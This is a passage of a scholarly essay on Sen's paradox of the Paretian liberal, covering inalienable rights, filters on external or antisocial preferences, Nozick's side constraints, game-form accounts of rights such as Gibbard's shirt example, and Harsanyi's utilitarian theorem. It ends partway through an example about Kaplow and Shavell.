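A right is alienable if its holder can transfer it or permanently give it up, and inalienable if she cannot. The American Declaration of Independence calls the rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness "unalienable". Thomas Hobbes held that people surrender their natural liberty when they form a state under a sovereign.

McQuillin and Sugden illustrate the stakes with an example loosely based on a passage by the economist Friedrich Hayek. A mineowner wants her workers to attend her church. An unemployed man wants a job and would rather not go to church, but he would go if the job required it.

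| | Worker | Mineowner |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | job, no church | job, church |
| Second choice | job, church | no job, church |
| Third choice | no job, no church | no job, no church |
| Last choice | no job, church | job, no church |

If freedom of worship is alienable, an employer who wants a churchgoing worker can hire a man under a contract that requires him to attend church. If it is inalienable, no contract can bind him, and she doesn't hire him because she can foresee that he would stay at home on Sundays. He ends up with no job and doesn't go to church, although both would have preferred him to have the job and go. So inalienable rights bring Sen's conflict back even when everyone is free to trade everything else.

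That result depends on the assumption that the mineowner cannot legally end the contract without the worker's consent. McQuillin and Sugden add that if she could dismiss him at will, she could threaten to do so unless he went to church, and he might then go. A law against selling a right may therefore achieve little unless it also limits the threats that others can use to get round it.

Before he takes the job, the worker has the same control over his Sundays under both versions of the law, because he can stay unemployed and do as he likes. The versions differ only in what he can do after he takes it. McQuillin and Sugden find the same pattern in the English marriage law that John Stuart Mill attacked in 1869. A single woman could decide how to invest her inheritance, but when she married, her husband took over the decision. She could keep control by never marrying. Mill thought this was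 poor protection, and proposed that whatever would belong to a wife if she were single should stay under her control in marriage.

An inalienable right can thus leave its holder worse off by his own judgment. In *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007), the economist Kaushik Basu seeks general rules for overriding free contracts, including such bargains. He wants these rules to appeal only to people's welfare, so that even a Paretian could accept them. One of his arguments, which he has applied to sexual harassment at work, concerns what happens when many such contracts are allowed. A single contract with a church clause benefits both parties and hardly affects anyone else. But if every mine may offer one, jobs without the clause may become scarce or badly paid. Workers who would never accept the clause would then be worse off, so allowing all such contracts would not be a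 Pareto improvement.

This is a good argument for protecting freedom of worship in a mining town, but it doesn't justify forbidding Prude's bargain with Lewd, which harms no third person. That would need a different reason, such as the view that nobody should hold enforceable authority over what another adult reads.

The worker may also not have agreed freely. Basu complains that economists rely on the idea of voluntary exchange but rarely ask what makes an exchange voluntary. Hayek thought that when unemployment is severe, an employer can use the threat of dismissal to coerce workers. If the mineowner is doing this, the worker's signature is weak evidence that he has waived any right.

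### Counting only what people want for themselves

The other possibility is to keep the rights and drop some of the preferences. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for doing so in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He called a preference personal if it concerns what someone will have or do herself, and external if it concerns what other people will have or do. He argued that counting external preferences makes some people count twice.

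One of Dworkin's examples is a choice between building a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 people want to swim and 100 want to see plays. Another 30 do neither but support the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 110 to 100 if every preference counts, but the theatre wins by 100 to 80 if only personal preferences do. Dworkin objects that counting every preference lets each swimmer benefit from the wishes of people who think well of him as well as from his own, so the theatregoers lose because fewer people admire them.

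The same filter protects the owner of the pink walls. Her loss of 10 units was outweighed by the gains of twenty neighbours who wanted white paint, but those gains came entirely from their views about her house. Without them, the sum favours pink, however many neighbours there are. In the book example, Prude's personal preference is not to read and Lewd's is to read. If only these preferences count, both men favour Lewd reading over Prude reading, which reverses the unanimous preference that caused the conflict.

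Dworkin thought personal and external preferences were often too closely mixed for officials or ballots to separate, as when someone wants white colleagues because of a prejudice against black people. He therefore treated rights as a substitute for this sorting. A right takes a decision away from the majority when external preferences are likely to determine the result.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody is counted twice. Each of the 30 admirers has one preference, and the pool's total includes it once. Leaving it out would mean counting those 30 people for nothing. Hart also thought Dworkin had misidentified the wrong done when a majority stops someone from living as she chooses. In his view, she is wronged because she loses an important liberty, whatever kind of preference decided the outcome.

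Hart seems right about the arithmetic. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), Dworkin answered with a different argument. A welfare sum is supposed to be neutral between people, so it cannot consistently count a preference that some people's wants should count for less than others'. This works well against a Nazi's preferences about Jews, but it is less clear that it works against those of the neighbours, who may hate pink yet be happy for the owner's wishes to count in full.

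The filter also lets personal preferences through, even when they count against the owner. Suppose pink walls lower the value of every house on the street, and each of the twenty neighbours loses 1 unit as a result. Their preference for white is now personal, so it passes through the filter and outweighs the owner's by 20 to 10. If her right exists only to keep out external preferences, it doesn't protect her here. Anyone who believes she should still decide needs a reason that doesn't depend on the neighbours' motives.

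### Dropping only hostile or intrusive preferences

John Harsanyi, an economist known for an axiomatic defence of the welfare sum, proposed a narrower filter in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He excluded only antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that concern for other people's welfare rests on goodwill towards them. In his view, someone with hostile preferences still belongs to the moral community but has no claim to its help in satisfying them.

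This filter might remove Lewd's pleasure at the thought of Prude suffering through the novel. But it would keep the preference of a kinder Lewd who wanted Prude to read it for Prude's own good. It would also keep Prude's wish to save Lewd from corruption. Both would still prefer that Prude read the novel rather than Lewd, so the conflict would remain.

Sen himself proposes judging a preference by what it would do to someone else's rights. A person who respects her neighbours' choices even when she dislikes them may not want all of her preferences to count. Economists call such a person a liberal individual. Under Suzumura's definition, quoted by Gotoh and colleagues, she asks society to count only the parts of her preferences that are compatible with what others want within their own protected spheres.

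Suppose that Prude is a liberal individual:

1. Lewd prefers reading the book to no one reading it, and this is Lewd's business. Prude withdraws his opposite preference.
2. Prude still prefers no one reading to reading the book himself, which is his own business, so he keeps that preference.
3. These two preferences together put "Lewd reads" above "Prude reads". Prude therefore also withdraws his preference for reading the book himself over letting Lewd read it.

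Society now ranks "Lewd reads" first, "no one reads" second and "Prude reads" last. Prude has not changed his mind about anything. He would still rather read the book than let Lewd have it, but he doesn't want society to act on that. Sen revised the Pareto principle to apply only when everyone wants the shared preference to count, so a single liberal individual is enough to stop it. (The rights themselves must still be compatible.)

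The proposal fits a remark at the end of Sen's original paper that liberty may ultimately depend less on voting rules than on people learning to respect each other's personal choices. Sen later suggested in *Rights: Formulation and Consequences* (1996) that the paradox bears on what "preference" and "unanimity" mean and on how people form preferences when their lives affect one another.

Its weakness is that nobody has to be a liberal individual. If neither man withdraws a preference, the revised Pareto principle applies just as the old one did, and the circle returns. This is a particular problem for republicans such as Pettit. As *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues, they cannot easily assume the troublesome preferences away, and voluntary restraint looks no safer, because a neighbour who withdraws her preference today can press it tomorrow. A republican would do better with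 a court that disregarded meddlesome preferences whether or not their holders agreed, though someone would then have to stop the court from interfering at will.

### A wish that nobody be tortured

Some preferences about other people look respectable. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists several as nosy preferences, including not wanting strangers to see instructions for building a bomb, wanting to keep other people's personal data private, and wanting others to be treated fairly. A wish that strangers not be tortured is an even clearer case. Like the neighbours' wish for white walls, it concerns what happens to other people, but few would call it meddling.

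| Filter | Neighbours' dislike of pink walls | Lewd's delight in Prude's discomfort | A wish that strangers not be tortured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin: ignore external preferences | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Harsanyi: ignore antisocial preferences | counted | ignored | counted |
| Sen: let people withdraw preferences that conflict with others' protected choices | withdrawn if the neighbours respect her right | withdrawn if Lewd respects Prude's right | counted |

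Ignoring people's wishes about the torture of others can have strange results. Suppose that inspections would stop prison guards from torturing an inmate. The inmate would be spared a loss of 500 units of welfare, and each of 1,000 taxpayers would lose 1 unit. Each taxpayer also cares enough about strangers to value the end of the torture at 2 units. If all preferences count, the taxpayers gain 1,000 units in total and the inmate gains 500. If only personal preferences count, the taxpayers lose 1,000 units and the inmate still gains 500, so the sum is against inspections even though, leaving the guards aside, all 1,001 people want them.

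Dworkin could reply that the inmate has a right not to be tortured, whatever the welfare sum. He would be correct, but the filter doesn't explain that right. Guards may torture an inmate to get a confession quickly and go home early, and their wish to go home early is a personal preference, which the filter still counts.

Harsanyi's filter gives the correct answer about torture because it counts the wish to spare strangers pain, which isn't hostile to anyone. But it gives the wrong answer about the pink walls. The neighbours feel no malice or envy towards the owner, so their dislike of pink counts, and twenty neighbours together outweigh the owner. Compassion doesn't distinguish the torture case from Lewd's either, because Prude may be as sincerely worried about Lewd's soul as the taxpayers are about the inmate. The difference is that Lewd wants to read the book and the inmate does not want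 to be tortured.

Sen's proposal takes account of that difference. A liberal individual withdraws preferences that conflict with what others want within their own protected spheres. The taxpayers' wish agrees with what the inmate wants for his own body, so they have no reason to withdraw it. This is the best result of the three, but it depends on assuming that the inmate's body lies in his sphere and that torturing him does not lie in the guard's. We can use the proposal to identify preferences that intrude on rights only after we have settled what the rights are on other grounds.

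Jonathan Riley, a political theorist who writes on Mill, restricts the use of the Pareto principle rather than people's preferences. Society uses the principle to choose the best code of rights and justice, and then applies it only to choices individuals make within that code. Riley also distinguishes having a right from how a person uses it. A code that lets each person decide what to read gives Lewd and Prude the same right, which Lewd uses by reading and Prude by refusing. Both might still prefer Prude to read instead of Lewd, but nobody may use that preference to overturn their choices. But the taxpayers' horror of torture can help justify a code that forbids it.

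This seems the most promising way to keep unanimity and rights together, because people have good reasons to want choices protected in general, even if they would like to control particular ones. Prude may hate Lewd's taste in novels and still not want to live under a code that lets others choose what Prude reads. But the Pareto principle doesn't guarantee a liberal code, because if everyone cared enough about what others read, they could unanimously prefer a code that allows censorship.

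A code that people have good reasons to accept can also leave everyone with an outcome that they all like less than another. In *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996), the economist Dennis Mueller found that a similar paradox can arise even with rights that all members of a community agree to in a constitutional contract. If the drafters chose the right actions to protect, though, the conflict should be rare and the loss of welfare small when it happens, and a community might well accept that loss.

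### Why giving up a right differs from losing it

None of these proposals refutes Sen's proof. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* groups Gibbard's solution with others that make rights compatible with the Pareto principle by weakening the concept of a right, and concedes that all of them have deficiencies. Gibbard's rule keeps the principle but lets rights lapse without the holder's consent. The filters and Riley's code protect rights more firmly by denying authority to some unanimous preferences.

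The contract requires the smallest concession from either side, since Prude keeps his right until he decides to give it up. In Hohfeld's terms, Prude has a claim against being made to read and a power to release others from the matching duty. Once he uses that power, Lewd does not wrong him by holding him to the deal. But if an official makes him read because both men would prefer it, she infringes his claim, because he has not waived it. The important difference is whether Prude could have refused, since the outcome is the same in both cases and so is everyone's welfare, apart from any resentment.

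That test is harder to apply when someone changes his mind. Suppose Prude agrees to read the whole novel but wants to stop at page 40. Forcing him to continue would respect last week's decision but override his present one. English and American courts face a similar problem with contracts for personal services. If a singer refuses to perform, they will normally order her to pay damages, but they will not force her to sing. On that model, Prude could close the book and compensate Lewd for his disappointment. His promise would justify making him pay, whereas a vote of his neighbours could do so only if he had agreed to be bound by it.

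## Are rights part of the social ranking or limits on it?

In Sen's theorem, a right determines part of society's ranking. Nozick rejected this view of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his view, people exercise their rights first, and society then chooses among the options that remain.

### Nozick's reply to Sen

Suppose the residents of the street with the pink walls also have to choose between a new lamp and a new bench. Together with the choice of pink or white walls, this makes four possible results. On Sen's approach, society ranks all four, and the owner's preference for pink settles part of the ranking. On Nozick's approach, the owner paints her walls pink, which rules out the two results with white walls. Her neighbours can still rank all four results however they like, but the residents now choose only between the lamp and the bench.

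In *Paretian Efficiency, Rawlsian Justice and the Nozick Theory of Rights*, Mezzetti (1987) quotes the central passage, where Nozick wrote that the exercise of rights "fixes some features of the world". A social ranking can guide the choice among whatever is left, "if there are any choices left to make!" In the book example no choices are left, because if the book is lying on a table, Prude leaves it there and Lewd reads it. Nobody has to rank the three outcomes, so there is no circle.

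The reply assumes that rights are compossible, meaning that everyone can exercise all their rights at once. But two people cannot both read a single copy on the same evening. Pattanaik and Xu observe that the book example is an allocation problem, in which a planner must give one object to one person. Nozick's procedure therefore cannot begin until someone settles who owns the book. Claimed rights may also conflict between neighbours, as when Dora claims a right to practise the trumpet at home and Emil, next door, claims a right to sleep.

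Nozick could avoid that clash by defining the rights more narrowly, for instance by letting Dora play only until ten at night. Dowding and van Hees (2003), in *The Construction of Rights*, question whether rights are compossible. Even if careful definitions can make them so, someone has to decide whether Dora stops at ten or at eight, and a procedure that takes the rights as already defined cannot settle that.

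### One violation to prevent five

Nozick's reply to Sen applies his general view that rights are side constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that these rights exist before any government or contract and mainly require people not to do certain things to others. They bind groups as well as individuals, so a majority must respect a person's rights even if it outvotes that person or expects that violating them would make society better.

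Many philosophers give rights a weaker role, which Brink (2024) calls contributory in *Two Conceptions of Rights*. On this view, a right is an important reason that often determines what to do, but other reasons can outweigh it. Thomson's case of the locked box of medicine is an example, because the child's need outweighs the owner's claim.

Someone could also treat respect for rights as a goal and try to minimize the total number of violations. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". Suppose the police could search an innocent woman's house without a warrant and find an address that would let them prevent five burglaries. If each burglary is as serious a violation as the search, a utilitarian about rights would order the search, because it would prevent five violations at the expense of one. If the woman's right is a side constraint, the police must not search her house, even though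 five other people's rights will then be violated.

Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* discusses a sheriff who can execute one innocent person to prevent a riot that will kill ten. On Nozick's view, the sheriff has a duty not to kill innocent people but no duty to protect them from being killed, so his dilemma is only apparent. He may save the ten if he can do so without violating anyone's rights, but he is not required to.

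Critics find this odd. If violating a right is so bad, why forbid one violation that would prevent five?

Nozick noted that someone may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. A utilitarian extends this reasoning to society and lets one person be harmed if others gain more than that person loses. Nozick objected that society consists only of separate people, each with one life, and is not a further person who gets the benefit, so in his view the person who is harmed is simply used for the others.

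The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two weaknesses in this argument. First, a utilitarian need not believe in any such social person, since she may think it is rational to reduce losses wherever they fall. Second, even if Nozick is right that one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss, it follows only that nobody has a reason to sacrifice herself for the total. He also needs to show that other people wrong her if they impose the sacrifice. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) tries to show this by arguing that if each person is free not to sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome, the reasons for that freedom also require others not to take it away by force.

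This helps explain why the woman may refuse to give up her privacy and why the police should respect her refusal. It less clearly explains why her right should prevail over those of the five householders, because they are separate people too. Nozick's conclusion also requires the premise that the police are more responsible for searches they carry out than for burglaries they fail to stop.

Even that distinction does not cover every case. As the University of Virginia's *Nozick on Rights* (2019) notes, a constraint holds even if obeying it now means the same agent will violate it many times later. Suppose an official has mistakenly sent crews to repaint five houses and can call them back only by painting a signal on a sixth person's wall. All six violations would be hers, yet the constraint forbids her to paint the signal. Many people would surely tell her to paint it and pay for the damage.

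The stakes in that example are low, and a defender of constraints might answer that killing is different. If so, the strength of a constraint depends on what it protects. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) makes a related criticism, that Nozick moves from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick's argument gives good grounds for some limit on using people for the benefit of others, but much weaker grounds for a limit without exceptions. He left open whether constraints hold in a catastrophe.

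### Two people choose their shirts

Nozick's point against Sen concerns what kind of thing a right is, not how much weight it carries, so even someone who rejects absolute constraints can accept it. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and the economists Robert Sugden, Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed the point using game forms. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome that each combination of actions produces. Adding people's preferences over those outcomes turns it into a game.

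Gibbard's shirt example is the standard illustration. Emil and Dora each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, and each has a right to choose which to wear. Each therefore has two actions, and the four combinations produce four outcomes. Emil wants their shirts to match and Dora wants them to differ. In full, their preferences are:

| | Emil | Dora |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | both white | Emil white, Dora blue |
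| Second choice | both blue | Emil blue, Dora white |
| Third choice | Emil white, Dora blue | both white |
| Last choice | Emil blue, Dora white | both blue |

Gibbard considered a stronger condition than Sen's, which makes each person decisive over every pair of outcomes that differs only in that person's own affairs. Emil is then decisive whenever two outcomes differ only in the colour of his shirt, and Dora whenever they differ only in the colour of hers. This has four consequences:

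1. When Dora wears white, Emil prefers to wear white. "Both white" therefore ranks above "Emil blue, Dora white".
2. When Emil wears blue, Dora prefers to wear white. "Emil blue, Dora white" therefore ranks above "both blue".
3. When Dora wears blue, Emil prefers to wear blue. "Both blue" therefore ranks above "Emil white, Dora blue".
4. When Emil wears white, Dora prefers to wear blue. "Emil white, Dora blue" therefore ranks above "both white".

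The four steps bring the ranking back to where it began. None of them uses the Pareto principle, so giving up that principle, as Sen recommended, would not remove the cycle. On Gibbard's description, two people's rights to choose their own clothes contradict each other.

Suzumura (2007) explains the general reason in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*. An assignment of rights is incoherent if a chain of outcome pairs belonging to different people leads back to the starting outcome, as the four steps above do. Michael Farrell and Gibbard showed that incoherent rights always produce a contradiction for some preferences, and that coherent rights never do so by themselves. Coherent rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle, as they do in the book example.

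Gibbard also considered a weaker condition that avoids the contradiction. Under this condition, a person's preference prevails only if it is unconditional, as when he prefers white whatever the other person wears. Emil's preference depends on Dora's shirt and hers depends on his, so the condition protects neither of them. This is a strange account of the right to choose a shirt, because a boy who wants to dress like his older brother has the same right to pick his own clothes as a boy who always wears blue.

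The game form needs no such restriction. Emil puts on a shirt, Dora puts on a shirt, and some combination results. Each has exercised the right in full, so the rights do not conflict. The circle remains only in that one of them will always be disappointed, which is not a contradiction. If the shirts match, Dora wishes she had worn the other one, and if they differ, Emil wishes he had. Peleg (1998), in *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, identifies this situation with the game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't.

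Peleg also shows that the order of choice matters. If Dora dresses first and Emil sees her shirt before choosing his, he can make sure their shirts match. He can't do that if they dress at the same time. Emil's right gives him power only over his own shirt, and the additional power to match comes from dressing second.

### How Sen's condition misdescribes a free choice

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argued in 1992 that even Sen's weaker condition, under which each person needs only one protected pair, misdescribes the right to choose a shirt. Pattanaik and Xu retell this argument, which uses the preferences in the table.

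Suppose Emil and Dora dress at the same time and know nothing about each other's preferences. Both are cautious, so each picks the shirt whose worst possible result is less bad. For Emil, the worst result of wearing white is his third choice, and the worst result of wearing blue is his last. The same is true for Dora, so both wear white.

Now suppose Dora is decisive over "both white" and "Emil white, Dora blue", which differ only in the colour of her shirt, and she prefers the second. Sen's condition then rules out both wearing white if her preferred outcome is available, which it was, since she had a blue shirt in the wardrobe. The condition therefore implies that society has failed to respect her right, although she picked the white shirt herself and nobody interfered. If she were decisive over the other pair instead, a suitable set of preferences could create the same problem.

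It is a mistake to treat Dora as choosing between complete outcomes, because an outcome includes both shirts and she controls only her own. If she knew that Emil would wear white, her choice would settle the whole outcome. She would wear blue, and Sen's condition would describe her right correctly. Pattanaik and Xu trace the problem to the assumption that if society rejects an outcome when only two are possible, it must also reject that outcome when more are possible. This is a sensible requirement for a planner, but people who dress without consulting each other have no reason to satisfy it.

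Pattanaik and Xu extend the argument by supposing that Emil and Dora are optimists, each picking the shirt that could lead to the best outcome. Emil still wears white, but Dora now wears blue, so the outcome has changed although nobody's preferences have. A social choice rule, by definition, gives the same result whenever the preference profile and the available outcomes are the same, so no such rule can describe what happens when these two people choose freely. This is a more serious problem for Sen's approach than the circle, because weakening his condition further would not solve it.

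### Rights to an outcome

Sen replied, in articles from 1983 and 1992, that outcomes still matter for some rights. As Mezzetti notes, he pointed out that people cannot always control the decisions that concern their rights. An unconscious patient whose religion forbids blood transfusions can't act, so nobody can respect her right by leaving her free to act. Her doctor respects it by bringing about the outcome she would have chosen. Sen's description fits this case much better than Nozick's.

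An example of Peleg's raises a similar issue for people who are awake. Smokers and non-smokers share an office whose air can be smoky or clear. One rule lets everyone decide whether to smoke. Another forbids smoking when a non-smoker is present, so any non-smoker can secure clear air. Each rule corresponds to a game form and leaves everyone some freedom of action. Choosing between them requires asking who will end up breathing smoke. Game forms can represent a right to clean air, but the reason for having that right is its effect on the outcome.

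Pattanaik and Xu also doubt that game forms can leave out preferences and motives entirely. Freedom of religion allows an employer to dismiss a worker, but not because he is a Muslim. A list of physical actions contains only "dismiss", without the reason, so it has to be supplemented. One could rule out a policy of dismissing the worker if he is a Muslim and keeping him if he is a Hindu, but the purpose of doing so is to exclude a motive.

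In one of their examples, a new law gives women the right to go out unescorted. A husband intends to break the law by punishing his wife if she goes out, and she stays at home. Her payoff is 100 if she stays at home and 10 if she goes out and he punishes her. The remaining question is what her payoff would be if she went out and he did nothing.

If going out would be worth 40 to her, she would stay at home anyway, and Pattanaik and Xu don't think he has actually violated her right. They still feel uneasy, because he would violate it if her wishes changed. If going out would be worth 120, only his threat keeps her indoors, and they conclude that he has violated her right. The game form and the couple's actions are the same in both cases, and only what she wants differs.

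A republican such as Pettit might say that the husband's power makes her unfree in both cases. But a judge deciding whether the threat had harmed her would need to know whether she had wanted to go out. So Nozick's side is right about how to describe a free choice of shirt, and Sen is right that outcomes and preferences still matter in deciding which rights people should have and whether someone has violated them.

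### Free choices that leave everyone worse off

Sen's theorem was about rights and the Pareto principle, and so far the game form has dealt only with the rights. Suppose that Emil and Dora no longer care about matching. Each gains 1 unit of welfare from wearing blue but loses 2 if the other wears blue, because each finds the colour hideous on the other. If both start with 2 units when wearing white, their payoffs are:

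| | Emil wears white | Emil wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Dora wears white | Dora 2, Emil 2 | Dora 0, Emil 3 |
| Dora wears blue | Dora 3, Emil 0 | Dora 1, Emil 1 |

If Emil wears white, Dora gets 3 units from wearing blue and 2 from wearing white. If he wears blue, she gets 1 from wearing blue and 0 from wearing white. Each does better in blue whatever the other wears, so both wear blue and get 1 unit each. They would have got 2 each if both had worn white.

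This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Each would wear blue even knowing the other's plans. Peleg points out that the shirt game form can produce every kind of game in which two people have two actions each, depending on their preferences. The same holds for any two rights that give their holders two actions each and lead to four different outcomes. So if people may have any preferences, no such pair of rights can guarantee an efficient outcome, meaning one that no other outcome would improve on for everyone. *Game Forms, Rights, and the Efficiency of Social Outcomes* (1997), by Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini, examines this tension further.

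Gärdenfors thought that agreements could resolve the conflict between rights and efficiency. He treated the exercise of rights as a game in which people can act in groups. If everyone together can bring about any outcome, and rational people always make deals that benefit them all, the result will be efficient. McQuillin and Sugden reply that the members of a group must also be bound by their agreement, which an inalienable right prevents, as in their example of the mineowner and the worker. They add that many defenders of game forms, including Sugden himself and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, have accepted that the conflict is unavoidable.

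This resolves only half of Sen's conflict. Rights no longer make society's ranking circular, because they no longer determine any part of it. But a society that respects them will sometimes end up with an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one. An official committed to the Pareto principle would still have to order Emil and Dora to wear white shirts, which would also produce the higher welfare sum, 4 units rather than 2. On Nozick's view, she has no authority to give that order, however accurately she has measured their welfare. He can hold this view consistently, but he must accept that letting people choose sometimes leaves everyone worse off.

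### How much is left to vote on

Mezzetti asked when one could follow Nozick without that drawback. He divided every outcome into a part for each person, such as her shirt or her walls, and a public part, such as the lamp or the bench. Each person decides her own part. The Pareto principle applies only to the public part, so if everyone prefers the bench to the lamp, they must not choose the lamp. He proved that these requirements are consistent, provided that people's preferences about their own part don't depend on the other parts. If people also don't care about one another's parts, the full Pareto principle holds as well.

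Those conditions are demanding. Emil and Dora fail the first when they care about matching, and they fail the second when they hate seeing each other in blue. Mezzetti concluded that restricting the Pareto principle to public matters may be as far as one can go if rights always come first, but he doubted that they always should. He thought that whether to modify the rights or the principle depends on the case, and that it is hard, if not impossible, to judge institutions without considering their outcomes.

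One of Mezzetti's reasons is that his formal version of Nozick's theory gives people no choice about whether to use their rights or bargain them away. That is a fault in the formal version more than in Nozick's own theory, which allows people to waive their rights, as boxers do when they agree to a fight. Mezzetti's worry about markets is harder to answer. What a person can choose for herself in a market depends on prices, and at some prices her protected sphere may become very small. Someone who can't afford paint has the same right to pink walls as an owner who can, and Nozick's procedure would not distinguish between them.

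Ungureanu (2022), in *Paradoxul libertarian in cadrul informational nozickian*, accepts side constraints as a theory of rights but argues that Nozick's answer to Sen is inconsistent with that theory. He also argues that Sen's framework cannot represent side constraints at all, and proposes a solution in a framework that contains more information. More information might be needed because white walls look the same whether the owner painted them or her neighbours did so overnight, and we need the history to know whether anyone crossed a limit. Sen could reply that a complete description of an outcome includes its history, but he would then have to rank acts along with results, which brings him closer to Nozick.

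Nozick's reply is also in tension with the rest of his book. It leaves the lamp and the bench for society to decide. But somebody has to pay for a lamp, and Nozick thought that taxing an unwilling resident to benefit her neighbours violates her rights. If her right to her money also comes first, the residents may have nothing left to vote on except how to use voluntary contributions.

That result comes from Nozick's long list of rights, not from the idea that rights come before votes. Someone who believes in public schools and progressive taxes can also put rights before votes, but with a shorter list of rights. Such a list could let the owner choose the colour of her walls but leave the majority to decide how much she pays for the lamp.

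## Can a greater sum of welfare justify infringing a right?

Unlike Nozick, a utilitarian thinks people should always do whatever produces the most welfare overall. If she is right, the twenty neighbours who each gain 1 unit from white walls have a good case for repainting them, even though the owner loses 10.

Utilitarians long gave little reason for adding different people's welfare together. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves finds no justification in Jeremy Bentham, who simply told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on each person, and hardly more in Mill. Harsanyi supplied an argument in the 1950s.

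### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived addition from premises that do not mention it. They concern prospects, which are options whose results depend on chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state them roughly as follows, for a fixed group of people:

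- The ranking of prospects by how good they are for each person obeys expected utility theory.
- The moral ranking, by how good prospects are overall, obeys it too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

In expected utility theory, each outcome has a number, its utility, and one prospect ranks above another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher. For example, Dora's best outcome can be assigned 1 and her worst 0. If an outcome in between is as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of the best and a 40 per cent chance of the worst, its utility is 0.6.

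The theorem states that the moral ranking must then follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose Dora's middling outcome has a utility of 0.6 and Emil's has a utility of 0.5. On the moral scale, let 1 be the value of both getting their best outcomes and 0 the value of both getting their worst. Suppose also that it is worth 0.5 for one of them to get the best while the other gets the worst, whichever of them it is. The value of both getting their middling outcomes follows in four steps:

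1. Compare two coin tosses. In the shared toss, heads gives both people their middling outcomes and tails gives both their worst. In the split toss, heads gives only Dora her middling outcome and tails gives only Emil his, while the other person gets the worst. Each person has a 50 per cent chance of a middling outcome either way, so the tosses are equally good for both people and therefore equally good overall.
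2. Tails in the shared toss has a value of 0. The tosses can be equally good only if "both middling" is worth as much as "only Dora middling" and "only Emil middling" added together.
3. "Only Dora middling" is as good for Dora as a 60 per cent chance of her best outcome, and Emil gets his worst outcome regardless. Its overall value is therefore 60 per cent of 0.5, or 0.3. By the same reasoning, "only Emil middling" is worth 0.25.
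4. "Both middling" is therefore worth 0.55, which is half of Dora's utility plus half of Emil's.

The theorem itself allows unequal weights. Making them equal requires assuming that well-being is comparable between people and that it makes no moral difference who has which level of it.

The first step depends mainly on the premise about what is good for everyone, which gives rights no independent weight. The premise ranks two outcomes equally if they are equally good for each person, even if bringing one about required violating a right. Anyone who thinks that rights matter apart from welfare will reject this premise, so the theorem gives her little reason to change her mind.

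Other critics reject the use of expected utility theory for moral rankings. The economist Peter Diamond gave the best-known reason in 1967. Suppose there is one dose of a drug, and giving it to Dora would be as good as giving it to Emil. Tossing a coin seems fairer than handing the dose to either of them, but expected utility theory implies that all three choices are equally good.

### Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism

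Sen objected that someone who accepts every premise of Harsanyi's theorem need not become a utilitarian, because the theorem's numbers come from how a person's good depends on risk and may not measure how much well-being she has. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), Harsanyi's results were first acclaimed as pathbreaking, but Sen then charged that they were hardly relevant to social ethics. John Weymark developed the criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

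Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a case in which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people could have 5 units of well-being each, or one could have 10 and the other none. Total well-being is 10 either way, but the utilities add up to about 4.5 when the two share equally and 3.2 when one person has everything, so Harsanyi's theorem ranks sharing higher. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when the person who receives it is worse off. The theorem is compatible with this view as long as risk to a person's well-being makes a prospect worse for that person in the same way.

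But Sen's objection does not help the owner of the pink walls. Suppose her well-being is 100 with pink walls and 90 with white, and each neighbour's is 9 with pink and 10 with white. Under the square-root rule, painting the walls white lowers her score by about 0.51 and raises each neighbour's by about 0.16. Four neighbours are enough to outweigh her, whereas a plain sum would require more than ten. Prioritarianism protects people who are badly off, but a right is supposed to protect its holder even if she is well off.

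Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale until decision theory provided one. She compares well-being to the size of a box. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by trying to get them through a door, but "twice as big" might refer to the volume or to the length of a side. If utilitarians had never settled what twice as much well-being meant, Harsanyi was free to measure it by attitudes to risk. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". Mongin (1994) also thinks that restating the theorem answers at least one of Sen's major objections.

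Even if Greaves is right, Harsanyi's theorem supports only the rule for adding up well-being. She treats that rule as one of three parts of textbook utilitarianism, along with an account of well-being and the claim that one ought to bring about the best outcome. Someone who believes in side constraints could accept that the street would be better with white walls and still deny that anyone may paint the owner's house without her permission.

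### A small benefit for everyone

The lawyers and economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued more directly against giving rights any weight of their own. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001) shows that a method that scores outcomes partly by something other than people's utilities must sometimes rank one outcome above another that everyone prefers. The proof assumes that the score is continuous in at least one good, so that a small enough change in how much of it people have changes the score only slightly.

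Suppose the police could secretly search Dora's house, find nothing and leave no trace, without affecting anyone's welfare. An official scores outcomes by adding up the welfare of five people and subtracting 5 points if the police violate Dora's right.

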